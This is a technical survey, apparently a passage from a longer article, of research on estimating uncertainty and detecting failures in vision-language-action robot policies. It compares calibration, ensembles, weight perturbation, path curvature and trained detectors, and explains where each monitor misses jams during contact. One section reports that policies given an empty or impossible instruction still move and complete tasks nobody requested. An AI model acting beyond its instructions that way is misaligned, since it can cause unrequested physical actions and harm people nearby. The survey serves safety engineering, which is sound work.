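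Rephrasing the instruction also affected the robot's movements. The first movement stayed exactly the same in only 10–43% of cases, depending on the suite, though the differences were mostly small. Averaging over the 20 wordings removes some of this sensitivity, but it offers no obvious way to detect a plug caught on a rim, because all 20 are paired with the same image.

The second remedy corrects each action dimension separately. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst. A single correction for the overall confidence can't remove such differences. Zollo and Zemel therefore applied Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes, to each dimension before averaging:

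corrected *c* = (1/7) · Σ σ(α · *p* + β), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

The researchers fitted a separate α and β for each dimension on 20% of the runs and tested them on the other 80%, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases, without changing the robot's actions.

A single rising curve changes the confidence values but not the order of the runs, so the AUROC stays the same. Separate curves can change the order, but Zollo and Zemel measured their calibration error, not how well they ranked failures. A team that uses either remedy still has to check whether the corrected score separates successful runs from failed ones.

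All of these experiments used models fine-tuned for the test tasks and ran in simulation, so the remedies remain untested on real hardware. The dimension-by-dimension method also needs token probabilities, which a flow-matching head does not produce. Zollo and Zemel warn that a well-calibrated policy can still fail often or break physical safety limits.

### Disagreement that measures the added noise

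A monitor can instead compare several sampled actions, but what their disagreement means depends on where the differences come from.

Singh and colleagues used a method that takes one action from the policy and adds random noise to make each candidate:

*a*ₖ = *a*₀ + σ · *ξ*ₖ

Here *a*₀ is the policy's action, *ξ*ₖ is a fresh random draw, and σ sets the noise level (it is not the S-shaped curve above). The researchers used five noise levels between 0.02 and 0.20. The disagreement score is based on the largest distance between any two candidates.

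They compared the scores with the noise level and with safety violations using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (identical). Disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise level and −0.007 with violations. A confidence score based on the policy's action probabilities tracked violations no better, with a correlation of 0.98 with the noise level and −0.05 with violations. The correlations for a second model, π0-FAST, were nearly the same.

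The formula shows why disagreement fails here. The difference between two candidates is

*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ = σ · (*ξ*ᵢ − *ξ*ⱼ)

The policy's action cancels out of the score, so at a fixed noise level the score depends only on the random draws. It is therefore as likely to be high when the plug is about to jam as when the plug is sliding in smoothly.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the test with differences that came from the model itself. They sampled action tokens according to the model's own probabilities, with a temperature setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common:

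| Correlation with | Noise level | Violations | Temperature | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way of making candidates | Added noise | Added noise | Token sampling | Token sampling |
| Policy confidence | 0.981 | −0.053 | 0.412 | −0.247 |
| Disagreement | 0.984 | −0.007 | 0.396 | −0.198 |
| Trained violation predictor | 0.143 | −0.380 | 0.078 | −0.401 |

Token sampling made the scores somewhat more informative about safety, but both still correlated more strongly with the sampling temperature than with violations. A small network trained on recorded violations did better with either method.

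The signs of the correlations in the table are odd. Disagreement and the trained predictor should both rise with danger, so both should correlate positively with violations. Taken literally, −0.198 means the candidates disagreed less in the dangerous cases. The sizes of these correlations are therefore easier to rely on than their signs.

It is also unclear which version of OpenVLA-OFT Singh and colleagues used, which anyone repeating their experiment would need to know. They sampled from the model's discrete action tokens, but the version that Lee and Har tested has a regression head and no tokens to sample.

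The study is a preprint, and all its robots and forces are simulated. The argument against added noise follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the simulator, but the partial recovery with token sampling is an experimental result that other groups still need to reproduce.

### Policies that move without an instruction

A policy may still move when its uncertainty is high. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six trained policies with an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen that had ten possible tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. Each policy started from the same 200 arrangements of the objects. A run counted as "not started" only if the arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task.

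No policy met that standard in a single run. Five of the six often went on to complete a task that nobody had requested:

| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed any task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% |
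| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% |

SmolVLA's gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 runs, so its low figure doesn't mean that it waited. Fast-WAM is a world action model, so the problem isn't limited to conventional VLAs.

Jang and colleagues trace the behaviour to the training data. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data therefore contain no examples in which the right response is to do nothing.

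Blocking the robot when there is no instruction solves only the simplest case. Given the instruction "do something", π0.5 completed a task in 180 of 200 runs. Given impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese", the two GR00T policies never stayed still and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs.

The researchers tested three more remedies:

- They put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This stopped none of the six policies, and it reduced SmolVLA's success on real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.
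- They compared the first action chunk with the one that the policy produced for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked for five policies. With π0.5, it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let through 34% of runs with the meaningless instruction "xxx".
- They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 with examples in which a missing or meaningless instruction meant "hold still". In 1,800 runs with such inputs, the three resulting policies completed no tasks. Two of them often let the arm drift more than 5 cm, though, and all three still acted on requests for objects that weren't there.

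The study used one simulated kitchen and didn't measure harm or confidence. It varied the instructions but not the contact conditions, so it doesn't show what a policy does when a plug jams. But ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of giving up on a jammed plug, just as they contain none of waiting for an instruction. A developer should therefore assume that the policy will keep sending movements after something goes wrong, and give a separate system the ability to stop the robot.

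### Why contact may make the score look better

The Stanford plug experiments showed that the correct movements shrink almost to zero during contact, which could make an uncertainty score fall just when precision matters most. The argument that follows is an inference, because none of the studies above compared confidence or variance across contact regimes.

Suppose a robot inserting a plug can tolerate an error of 20 mm during the approach but only 0.2 mm while it searches for the holes. If several sampled movements differ by about 5 mm during the approach and 0.3 mm during the search, the spread is a quarter of the permitted error in the approach and one and a half times the permitted error in the search. A monitor with a fixed variance threshold would still treat the search as far safer, because the variance falls from 25 to 0.09 square millimetres.

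Token probabilities can hide the same problem. OpenVLA divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins. If these cover a range of 40 mm, each bin is about 0.16 mm wide, so corrections of 0.05 mm to the left and 0.05 mm to the right can fall in the same bin. The policy could then give that bin a probability near 100% without distinguishing between the two directions.

Tang and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since many of their failed runs had low entropy most of the time. But their harmless spikes during handling suggest that contact sometimes raises the score. Ambiguity at the start of a grasp can also raise it. A single threshold could therefore miss a jam in one phase and stop a normal grasp in another.

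A team can check this on its own robot by recording the confidence score and the wrist force with synchronized timestamps. It should then compare failed and successful runs within each contact regime, and divide the spread of the movements by the error the regime allows. If the score distinguishes failed from successful runs only during the approach, it is not useful as a contact alarm.

Rescaling the policy's confidence can't help detect a contact failure when the policy's input lacks the information needed to identify it. If a jammed plug and a free one produce the same images and the same robot state, any score computed from that input alone has the same distribution in both cases.

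## Estimating uncertainty from the policy itself

A monitor can measure how much sampled actions differ, but it can't determine why from the samples alone. Suppose half of the samples slide a plug 1 mm to the left and half slide it 1 mm to the right. They may come from two policies that each produce both actions, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or from two policies that each produce only one, which is epistemic. To distinguish these cases, the monitor has to record which policy produced each sample. The spread within each policy is the aleatoric part of the variance, and the spread between the policies' means is the epistemic part. Repeated sampling from a single policy measures only the aleatoric part, so it reflects missing training data indirectly at best.

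Comparing means can also hide a disagreement. If one policy slides left or right with equal probability and the other doesn't move at all, both have a mean of 0 and the epistemic part vanishes. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, therefore start from entropy:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the pooled actions − average entropy of each policy's actions

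| First policy | Second policy | Epistemic part, by variance | Epistemic part, by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| always +1 | always −1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| −1 or +1 | always 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

Practical methods replace the full set of plausible weight settings with a second trained policy, altered copies of one policy, or a quantity that takes less compute and tends to rise and fall with epistemic uncertainty.

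### Comparing two trained policies

Römer and colleagues fine-tune the same base policy twice, with the training data in a different random order each time. One policy moves the robot, and the second only checks the first. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), compares the two policies while the action chunk is still being generated.

The acting policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the second policy predicts a direction for the same partly denoised chunk. The monitor squares the difference between the two directions, multiplies it by a weight and averages over the steps:

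VFD = average over steps of (1 − τ)/τ · ‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖²

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two directions, and τ is the noise level, which falls from 1 towards 0. With ten steps, the weight is 0 at the first step, 1 at the sixth and 9 at the last. If the two policies disagreed equally at every step, the last step would account for almost half of the score.

The weight comes from a proof that, for two exact flow-matching models, the weighted difference summed over all noise levels equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average divergence between pairs of policies is an upper bound on the entropy-based uncertainty, as far as a handful of policies can approximate it. With real networks and ten steps, VFD only estimates that bound.

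Comparing finished actions would be simpler, but it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty again. Two policies that can both go left or right can finish on opposite sides just because they started from different noise, even though they would adjust the same half-finished chunk in the same direction.

The difference shows in tests on the ten long LIBERO tasks. Römer and colleagues scored each task's opening scenes and compared the scores with the policy's success rate on that task. A value of 1 means that success always falls as uncertainty rises, and 0 means no relation:

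| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Entropy of the ensemble's actions, treated as one bell curve | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Distance between finished actions | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Entropy of one policy's sampled actions | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

These correlations compare whole tasks. Three of the ten tasks were in the training data from the start, so a score could correlate well just because it differs between tasks the data covered and tasks it didn't.

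To detect failures, the researchers computed VFD throughout each run and set the threshold using only successful runs. Balanced accuracy was 0.64 on a two-dimensional pushing task, 0.79 on a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, and 0.73 on 152 runs of a real arm with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background. The average of 0.72 was eight points above the best competing method, which looks for unfamiliar observations. VFD left 81% of successful runs uninterrupted, compared with 58% and 54% for two such novelty detectors. An unfamiliar object, such as a banana on the table, can trigger a novelty detector even though it rarely stops the robot from moving a bowl.

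The timing of the alarms is less reassuring for contact. The real arm carried out 15 commands a second and computed a new chunk after every 15, so the score updated only once a second. A plug can jam and exceed its force limit between two updates. Römer and colleagues also report an accuracy measure that penalises late alarms. The gap between this measure and ordinary balanced accuracy implies that the alarms for real-robot failures came, on average, after at least 30% of the longest run's duration had passed.

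A second policy needs its own fine-tuning and its own memory on the robot. The base policy took 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk on an RTX 5090 graphics card, and cheaper versions of the score lost little accuracy on the real-robot runs:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Added time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies, four noise levels, eight draws | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two policies, four noise levels, eight draws | 0.73 | 89 ms |
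| Two policies, one noise level, eight draws | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two policies, one noise level, one draw | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One policy and a perturbed copy, one draw | 0.68 | 29 ms |

Since epistemic uncertainty shrinks with relevant data, VFD can also guide data collection, in a procedure Römer and colleagues call SAVE. Each round, SAVE scores a pool of possible starting scenes, averages the scores by task, and samples tasks at random, favoring uncertain ones. A person then demonstrates each sampled task from its most uncertain scene. The policies train on a mixture of old and new demonstrations before the next round.

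With SmolVLA in simulation, SAVE needed half as many demonstrations as random selection to reach the same success rate. On the real arm, after 150 new demonstrations, average success was 47% with SAVE and 39% with the next best selection method. Most of the benefit in simulation came from picking the right task, which added 11.1 percentage points, while picking the right starting scene added 3.4. If a policy often fails with a plug in one corner of the table, demonstrations from that corner may help more than a more sensitive alarm.

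The three real tasks were placing a bowl, stacking a bowl and putting a Lego brick in a drawer, none of which requires as much precision as inserting a plug. Römer and colleagues themselves warn that some scenes may look simple but still be hard because of complex contact dynamics. SAVE would tend to skip those scenes.

### Perturbing the weights of one policy

Lee and Har avoid the second training run. Their perturbation-based failure detection (PFD) makes copies of one trained policy with slightly altered weights and measures how much the copies' actions differ. The actions should be nearly the same when the training data determine the right action, and differ more when the data don't.

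Each alteration adds a random matrix to a weight matrix *W* of the network:

altered *W* = *W* + (σ/√*d*) · *A* · *B*ᵀ

*A* and *B* are tall, narrow matrices of random numbers, *d* is the number of inputs to *W*, and σ sets the strength of the perturbation. The product has the same shape as *W* but takes far fewer random numbers to build. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, a full perturbation needs about 4.2 million, while *A* and *B* together need about 262,000 with Lee and Har's width of 64.

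For π0.5, the method makes four copies of the policy and alters one type of matrix in every layer of their vision-language part except the first. The original policy and the copies each generate a chunk of actions from the same image and starting noise, so any difference must come from the weights. The score is the variance across the five versions, averaged over all actions in the chunk and all seven dimensions. Only the original policy moves the arm. Each copy keeps the same alteration for the whole run, so the score doesn't jump merely because the monitor has drawn new random numbers.

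Over 6,000 simulated runs on LIBERO-PRO, PFD averaged an AUROC of 0.866, against 0.814 for sampling from the unaltered policy with different starting noise. It ranked failures better than sampling in all 12 test suites, although the size of its advantage varied:

| AUROC | Policy's success rate | PFD | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, moved objects | 43.8% | 0.961 | 0.943 |
| Object tasks, moved objects | 21.0% | 0.640 | 0.484 |
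| Goal tasks, moved objects | 32.8% | 0.891 | 0.848 |
| Long tasks, moved objects | 11.0% | 0.852 | 0.819 |

PFD's result on the object tasks was weak, but still the best of the five methods tested. One reason may be that copies of a policy that has memorised an object's old position all reach for the same wrong place, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. This can't be the whole explanation, because PFD did catch a run in which the robot carried a bowl to the plate's old position.

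An entropy score over actions sampled from a single policy beat PFD in six of the 12 suites, including all three versions of the long tasks, so the results also don't prove that isolating epistemic uncertainty is always best.

PFD needs no training, but Lee and Har needed failed runs to choose σ. The best value for π0.5 was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on their real arm. At 0.3, the real-arm AUROC was 0.40, which is worse than chance. They picked 0.1 from five candidates using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, a small sample for such a sensitive setting. Any team that fine-tunes its policy again should probably choose σ again too.

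In the final test with the black cup, PFD had an AUROC of 0.862 over 50 runs, compared with 0.803 for sampling and 0.948 for a novelty detector. Römer and colleagues found the reverse with unfamiliar background objects, where the novelty detector did worse. The robot must grasp the cup, so novelty in the cup is more likely to matter than novelty in the background.

The version by Römer and colleagues that needed the least computation also used a perturbed copy of the policy, made by adding random noise to weight matrices. Balanced accuracy was at most 0.62 when they perturbed only the action-generating part. It reached 0.68 only when they also perturbed the vision-language part, which supports Lee and Har's choice of where to make the changes. Stronger noise in the vision-language part lowered accuracy to below 0.46.

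### Measuring how far the denoising path bends

A flow-matching policy computes a direction at every denoising step. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these directions to estimate uncertainty without running anything else. Its score, accel, measures how much the path from noise to action bends.

To see why certainty makes the path straight, suppose that only one action *a*\* is right. From any point *x* on the way, the ideal direction is

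*v* = (*a*\* − *x*)/τ

or the remaining distance divided by the remaining noise level. A step along this direction shrinks both by the same proportion. The ratio therefore stays the same, and the path continues in a straight line at constant speed.

If several actions are right, the ideal direction points towards their average, weighted by how likely each is to lie behind the current blend of noise and action. The average moves as the noise clears, and the path bends after it. Take a starting value of 0.5 and four steps. With one right action at +1, the speed never changes. With −1 and +1 equally good, the exact formula gives these speeds:

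| Step | Only +1 is right | −1 and +1 are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.30 |

Both paths end at +1. The second one first heads for the average, 0, then turns round and commits to the right-hand side. The score adds up the changes in direction or speed and divides by the average speed:

accel = *p* · Σ‖*v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁‖ / Σ‖*v*ₜ‖

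where *p* is the number of steps. It is 0 for the first path and about 3.1 for the second.

Rao and colleagues prove that the average score rises with the spread of the right actions, but only when that spread is small and the network has learned the ideal directions exactly. A policy that is certain of the wrong action also produces a straight path.

Rao and colleagues then compared accel with the spread of repeatedly sampled chunks on trained policies. For π0.5, the rank correlation was 0.83 on a simple obstacle-avoidance task, 0.54 on LIBERO and 0.38 in the RoboCasa kitchens. Using only the first few denoising steps raised the correlation to 0.79 on LIBERO and 0.68 in RoboCasa. However, the best number of steps differed between models and benchmarks, and the researchers identified it after seeing the results. They also report that accel matched or beat several failure detectors that need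 more computation, under a realistic computing limit.

In their pictures of π0.5's directions, the paths ran nearly straight to a single action while the arm approached a mug. When grasping began, the paths split towards several actions because the policy had to decide whether and when to close the gripper. Rao and colleagues observe that such splits mostly appear near physical contact. In unfamiliar states, which often followed an unexpected collision or jitter, the paths curved sharply and ended far apart.

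Accel can rise during an ordinary grasp as well as a collision, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. When a plug touches the rim of its socket, the policy has a similar choice between sliding left, sliding right and pressing on. If the threshold is based mostly on free motion, normal first touches could set off the alarm. However, the pictures are selected examples and don't show how often this would happen.

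### Measuring distance from the demonstrations

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) measure how close the current observation is to the training demonstrations, without using the policy's actions. They compute the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers the policy's network uses to represent its inputs. Two images can differ in thousands of pixels and still have nearly the same embedding.

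To set up the method, a developer runs the demonstrations through the trained policy once and stores the embeddings. A formula called a Gaussian kernel then turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity:

*k* = exp(−distance²/(2ℓ²))

It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. The uncertainty is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain the further it gets from its data:

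*u*(*z*) = 1 − *k*(*z*, *Z*) · (*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹ · *k*(*Z*, *z*)

Here *z* is the current embedding, *Z* the stored embeddings, *K* the table of similarities among them, *I* the identity matrix and λ a small constant. The inverse prevents 50 nearly identical demonstrations from counting as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

With a single stored demonstration, the formula reduces to *u* = 1 − *k*²/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.001, an identical observation scores 0.001, one with a similarity of *k* = 0.5 scores 0.75, and a completely unfamiliar one scores 1. A new demonstration lowers the score of similar scenes as soon as the developer refits the formula. Neither scoring nor refitting requires failed runs or changes to the policy's weights.

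Keller and colleagues tried reading the embeddings from two places in SmolVLA. They used the output of the vision-language part, which the policy computes anyway, and the action-generating part near the end of denoising, which takes nine of the ten denoising steps to reach. Using the vision-language output, they could score observations up to about 50 times faster than with a two-policy ensemble, and setup in each round of fine-tuning was up to about 44 times faster.

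On LIBERO-10, these scores took less compute than the ensemble's and did about as well at ranking tasks by success rate and choosing new demonstrations. They did at least as well at deciding which starting scenes to hand to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. Keller and colleagues caution that scores can do well on this benchmark mainly by recognising which tasks the training data cover, so they also changed the inputs within single tasks. In these tests, separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the robot's state could identify which input was unfamiliar. Scores that combined the inputs could detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, such as a known object paired with an instruction from another task.

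The method needs the training demonstrations, which a team using a downloaded model may not have. The team can use its own fine-tuning demonstrations instead, but scenes covered only by the original training will then be scored as unfamiliar. The method also fails if the network gives two different situations the same embedding. A plug resting on the rim and a plug hovering just above it look almost identical to the cameras, so their embeddings could easily be close together. Both would then get a low score if the demonstrations contain either one.

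### Training the policy to predict its own error

A developer can also make uncertainty part of the policy's training. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, built a VLA with about six billion parameters that outputs a variance alongside every denoising direction. The training penalty for each number in the direction is

penalty = (error)²/(2 · variance) + ½ · log(variance)

The first term penalizes large errors when the predicted variance is small, and the second prevents the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. For an error of 2, the loss is 2.0 at a variance of 1, 1.19 at a variance of 4 and 1.51 at a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, so the network learns how large its errors usually are in each situation.

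A variance for each direction doesn't yet describe the final action. LM-X therefore carries it through the denoising steps:

new variance ≈ old variance + (σ · δ)² + 2δ · covariance

σ² is the predicted variance of the direction, and δ is the step size. With ten steps of 0.1 and a σ of 2, the middle term adds 0.04 each time, or 0.4 in all. The covariance term accounts for the way an error at one step changes the direction at the next. Estimating it takes extra derivative computations at every step.

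*Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) presents a closely related method for generating images. Its penalty includes a correction for the natural spread of the training targets, so the variance mostly reflects the network's error. The published LM-X penalty has no such correction. If demonstrators slid a plug both left and right, LM-X should predict a high variance even after learning both options perfectly. Lou and colleagues state that their variance doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify safety in unfamiliar conditions.

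LM-X also estimates progress towards the goal and predicts the movements up to the next meaningful event, such as reaching the position from which an insertion begins. In one real task, the robot picks up a part, inserts the part's 3 by 5 mm tip into a slot, and then adjusts the part until two small screw tips line up with their holes. The event prediction is useful here because each short movement makes sense only in relation to the next contact or alignment.

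The training data included more than 20,000 hours of recordings, over 1,000 of them from failed runs, and pretraining took 20 days on 64 NVIDIA B200 processors. Lou and colleagues found that the resulting signals gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning before a failure, compared with 0.93 seconds for a version without this pretraining. At 15 commands a second, those lead times equal about 23 and 14 commands.

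This would be enough time to stop a slow insertion. But the lead time is measured up to a task failure, and the plug may exceed its force limit well before that. Lou and colleagues also attribute the warnings to the model's signals in general, so they can't be credited to the variance alone. For detecting actions with a large error, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.49 to 0.59. Random guessing would score the share of actions that have a large error, so the figures are hard to interpret without that share. In these tests, the progress and event predictions helped determine the robot's movements, but the variance did not. Lou and colleagues leave using the signals to trigger a recovery for future work.

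### Keeping short spikes visible

All these methods produce many numbers per second, which a monitor has to combine into one score. The usual choice is to average them, but this can hide brief spikes that matter. When Tang and colleagues examined token entropies on long tasks, the average missed such spikes, while the maximum reacted to harmless ones.

Their remedy is to average over a short window, slide the window along the run and take the highest result:

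score = max over *t* of (*e*ₜ + *e*ₜ₊₁ + … + *e*ₜ₊*w*₋₁)/*w*

where *e* is the entropy at each step and *w* the length of the window. Suppose the entropy is normally 1 in a run of 300 steps. In a successful run it rises to 4 for one step, and in a failed run it rises to 4 for six steps in a row:

| Way of combining | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the run | 1.01 | 1.06 |
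| Highest value | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest average over 10 steps | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The window separates the runs because the failure lasts longer than the harmless spike. This works only if real failures also last longer than harmless spikes. In SafeVLA-Bench, simulated force peaks on LIBERO typically lasted a single control step, though the uncertainty that precedes such a peak might last longer.

Averaging over the seven action dimensions causes the same problem. If the entropy of the sideways movement rises from 1 to 4 while the other six stay at 1, the average rises only to 1.43. Tang and colleagues give each dimension its own weight. They also give more weight to moments when the commanded movement reverses direction, because shaking often precedes a failure. But an arm inserting a plug may reverse direction as part of a normal search for the holes, so weighting reversals more heavily could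 make detection worse during that task.

An automatic search chose the window length, the dimension weights and the emphasis on reversals by maximising the AUROC on labelled runs. The search needs only about 50 runs and less than five minutes of computing, but some of those runs must be failures. The full method had the best AUROC in three of the four LIBERO suites. The search allowed windows from 10 to 100 steps. At 15 commands a second, 100 steps take nearly seven seconds, so a jam that has just begun would barely change the average.

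PFD averages over the actions in a chunk, the dimensions and the last five chunks. Suppose the variance of the sideways movement jumps from 1 to 10 for one chunk and everything else stays at 1. The average over seven dimensions is 2.29, and the average over five chunks is then 1.26. A tenfold jump in the direction that matters therefore raises the score by only 26%. A developer can log the score for each dimension and each chunk before averaging, then test which combination reacts to a jam in time.

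### What each method requires

The methods differ most in what a team needs before it can use them:

| Method | Training or tuning | Extra computation | Access needed | Uncertainty captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | None | Several extra chunks | Actions only | Mostly aleatoric |
| Windowed token entropy | Tuning on labelled runs | Negligible | Token probabilities | Mostly aleatoric |
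| VFD | A second fine-tuned policy | 32–89 ms on top of 170 ms | Weights of both policies | Mostly epistemic |
| PFD | None, but failed runs to choose σ | Up to four extra passes | Weights | Epistemic, close to the trained weights |
| accel | None | Almost none | Directions at each denoising step | Both, mixed |
| Kernel variance | One pass over the demonstrations | About a fiftieth of an ensemble's, at best | Embeddings and demonstrations | Distance from the demonstrations, a stand-in for epistemic |
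| LM-X variance | Full pretraining | Derivatives at each denoising step | A model built for it | Both, mixed |

A team that rents its policy through a hosted service can use only repeated sampling, and only if the service returns a fresh sample each time it receives the same image. With a downloadable flow-matching policy, accel takes so little compute that it is worth recording from the first day. Using a second fine-tuned policy has the best published evidence that it tolerates harmless novelty, and the added milliseconds are acceptable on a fixed installation. The kernel method suits a small onboard computer that can't hold two policies.

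The experiments on these methods judged runs by task success or by errors in the action, and none reported how well alarms matched breaches of a force limit. A policy may also be certain and well within its training data yet still press too hard because the demonstrators did. Copies of that policy would disagree little, and only a force reading or a label from a recorded run would reveal the problem.

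## Training a failure detector on recorded runs

A developer who has recorded a policy's runs can train a second, much smaller network to detect failures. This detector can learn from successful runs alone and raise an alarm when a new run looks different, or it can learn to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Successful runs are easy to collect, but a detector trained only on them measures how unusual a run is, not how badly it is going. A detector trained on both can learn directly what failure looks like, if the developer has recorded enough failures of the kinds it must catch.

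### Learning from successes alone

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which needs no failed runs. It turns each moment of a run into a score and compares the score with a threshold that varies over the run. They compared nine scores, and the most consistent was their own, logpZO. It uses a flow model, like the action head of many VLAs, but runs it from data to noise. After training on observations from successful runs, the model turns a familiar observation into ordinary random noise *Z*, close to zero. An unfamiliar observation ends up further out, so the score is the squared length:

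score = ‖*Z*‖²

If *Z* had only two numbers, (0.5, −1) would score 1.25 and (3, −4) would score 25.

The runner-up was random network distillation (RND). One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained on successful runs to reproduce its outputs. The second network matches the first less closely on data unlike those runs, so the distance between their outputs is used as the score.

Xu and colleagues tested policies trained for a single task, not VLAs. In four simulated tasks they sometimes moved the camera 10 cm during the run, and on a real two-armed robot they had the policies fold a towel and clean up a spill. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. Those averages use the best-performing score in each setting, and a developer can't know beforehand which score that will be. logpZO was among the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in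 simulation and 9 of 12 on the robot.

### Unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle

Most scores became less accurate when the real scenes changed but the thresholds still came from unchanged scenes, and some scores flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. In these tests, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or swapped the cleaning cloth for a green one when the training data contained only white and grey cloths. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene can correct for these changes, but someone has to collect such runs for every new scene.

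Xu and colleagues observe that many of these successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. This is a fair point for contact, since a jerky success may well have exceeded a force limit. But they didn't measure force, so we can't tell whether rough handling or just a green cloth triggered the alarms.

One remedy is to require a second sign of trouble. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine RND with the entropy of the policy's sampled actions in a detector called FIPER. At each step it samples a batch of action chunks, sorts the values for each dimension into bins and calculates how evenly they fill the bins. Entropy works better here than variance when there are several good ways to do a task. Take eight sampled sideways movements of a plug:

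| Sampled movements | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Four at −1 mm, four at +1 mm | 1.00 | 1 bit |
| Eight spread evenly from −1 to +1 mm, each in its own bin | 0.43 | 3 bits |

The first policy has two clear options and the second has no clear plan, yet the variance is higher for the first.

FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. A strange object on the table may leave the actions unaffected, and demonstrators who disagreed may produce scattered actions in a familiar scene. Neither alone need end in failure. Römer and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated and two real tasks, again with single-task policies:

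| Alarm when | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | 91% | 65% |
| Either score is high | 100% | 5% |

FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 78% with both scores, compared with 69% for logpZO, but it still interrupted about a third of the successful runs. The researchers picked the window length and type of threshold that worked best across these same five tasks, so FIPER may be less accurate on a new task.

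FIPER can miss unsafe contact because it raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions also vary. When a plug is resting on the rim of its socket, the camera image looks familiar and the policy may propose the same downward push in every sample, either of which is enough to prevent an alarm.

### Watching only the objects that matter

A detector can also ignore parts of the scene that are irrelevant to the task. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) monitors relations between pairs of objects, such as gripper and cup or cup and bowl. Before deployment, a vision-language model lists the relevant objects in successful demonstrations. It also compares short clips to judge which relations matter more at each stage and which clip is further along in the task. The policy then learns to estimate importance and progress itself, so the large model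 doesn't have to run on the robot.

During a run, a network condenses the 3D points of each pair into an embedding. An RND detector for that pair checks whether the embedding is normal for the current stage of the task. The alarm sounds if a pair looks abnormal and its estimated importance is above 0.5. A toy in the background belongs to no pair, so it should have little effect.

Schneider and colleagues recorded 178 runs on a real arm that placed a cylinder in a bowl, stood up a fallen cup and poured a ball from a cup. Of these, 135 failed. They ran the earlier detectors on the same recordings:

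| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFAIL | 58.5% | 11.6% | 73.4% |
| RAFAIL without the importance check | 85.9% | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| Action entropy alone | 46.7% | 16.3% | 65.2% |
| logpZO, averaged features | 26.0% | 23.3% | 51.3% |
| logpZO, highest features | 69.6% | 58.1% | 55.7% |
| FIPER, averaged features | 4.4% | 0% | 52.2% |

FIPER caught six of 135 failures, far below the 91% in its own study. The test conditions were unfavorable to it. This policy has no compact embedding for a novelty detector to use, so the researchers had to average its internal features or take their highest values. They also calibrated the detectors on 12 human-operated demonstrations per task, whereas Römer and colleagues used successful runs of the policy being monitored. Even so, a team shouldn't expect a detector to match its published accuracy on a different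 policy.

RAFAIL caught 81% of the failures in the pouring task but only 33% in the pick-and-place task. Schneider and colleagues warn that it may miss small errors in position and contact forces that don't change the visible geometry. A plug pressing on the rim half a millimetre from its holes is an example of both.

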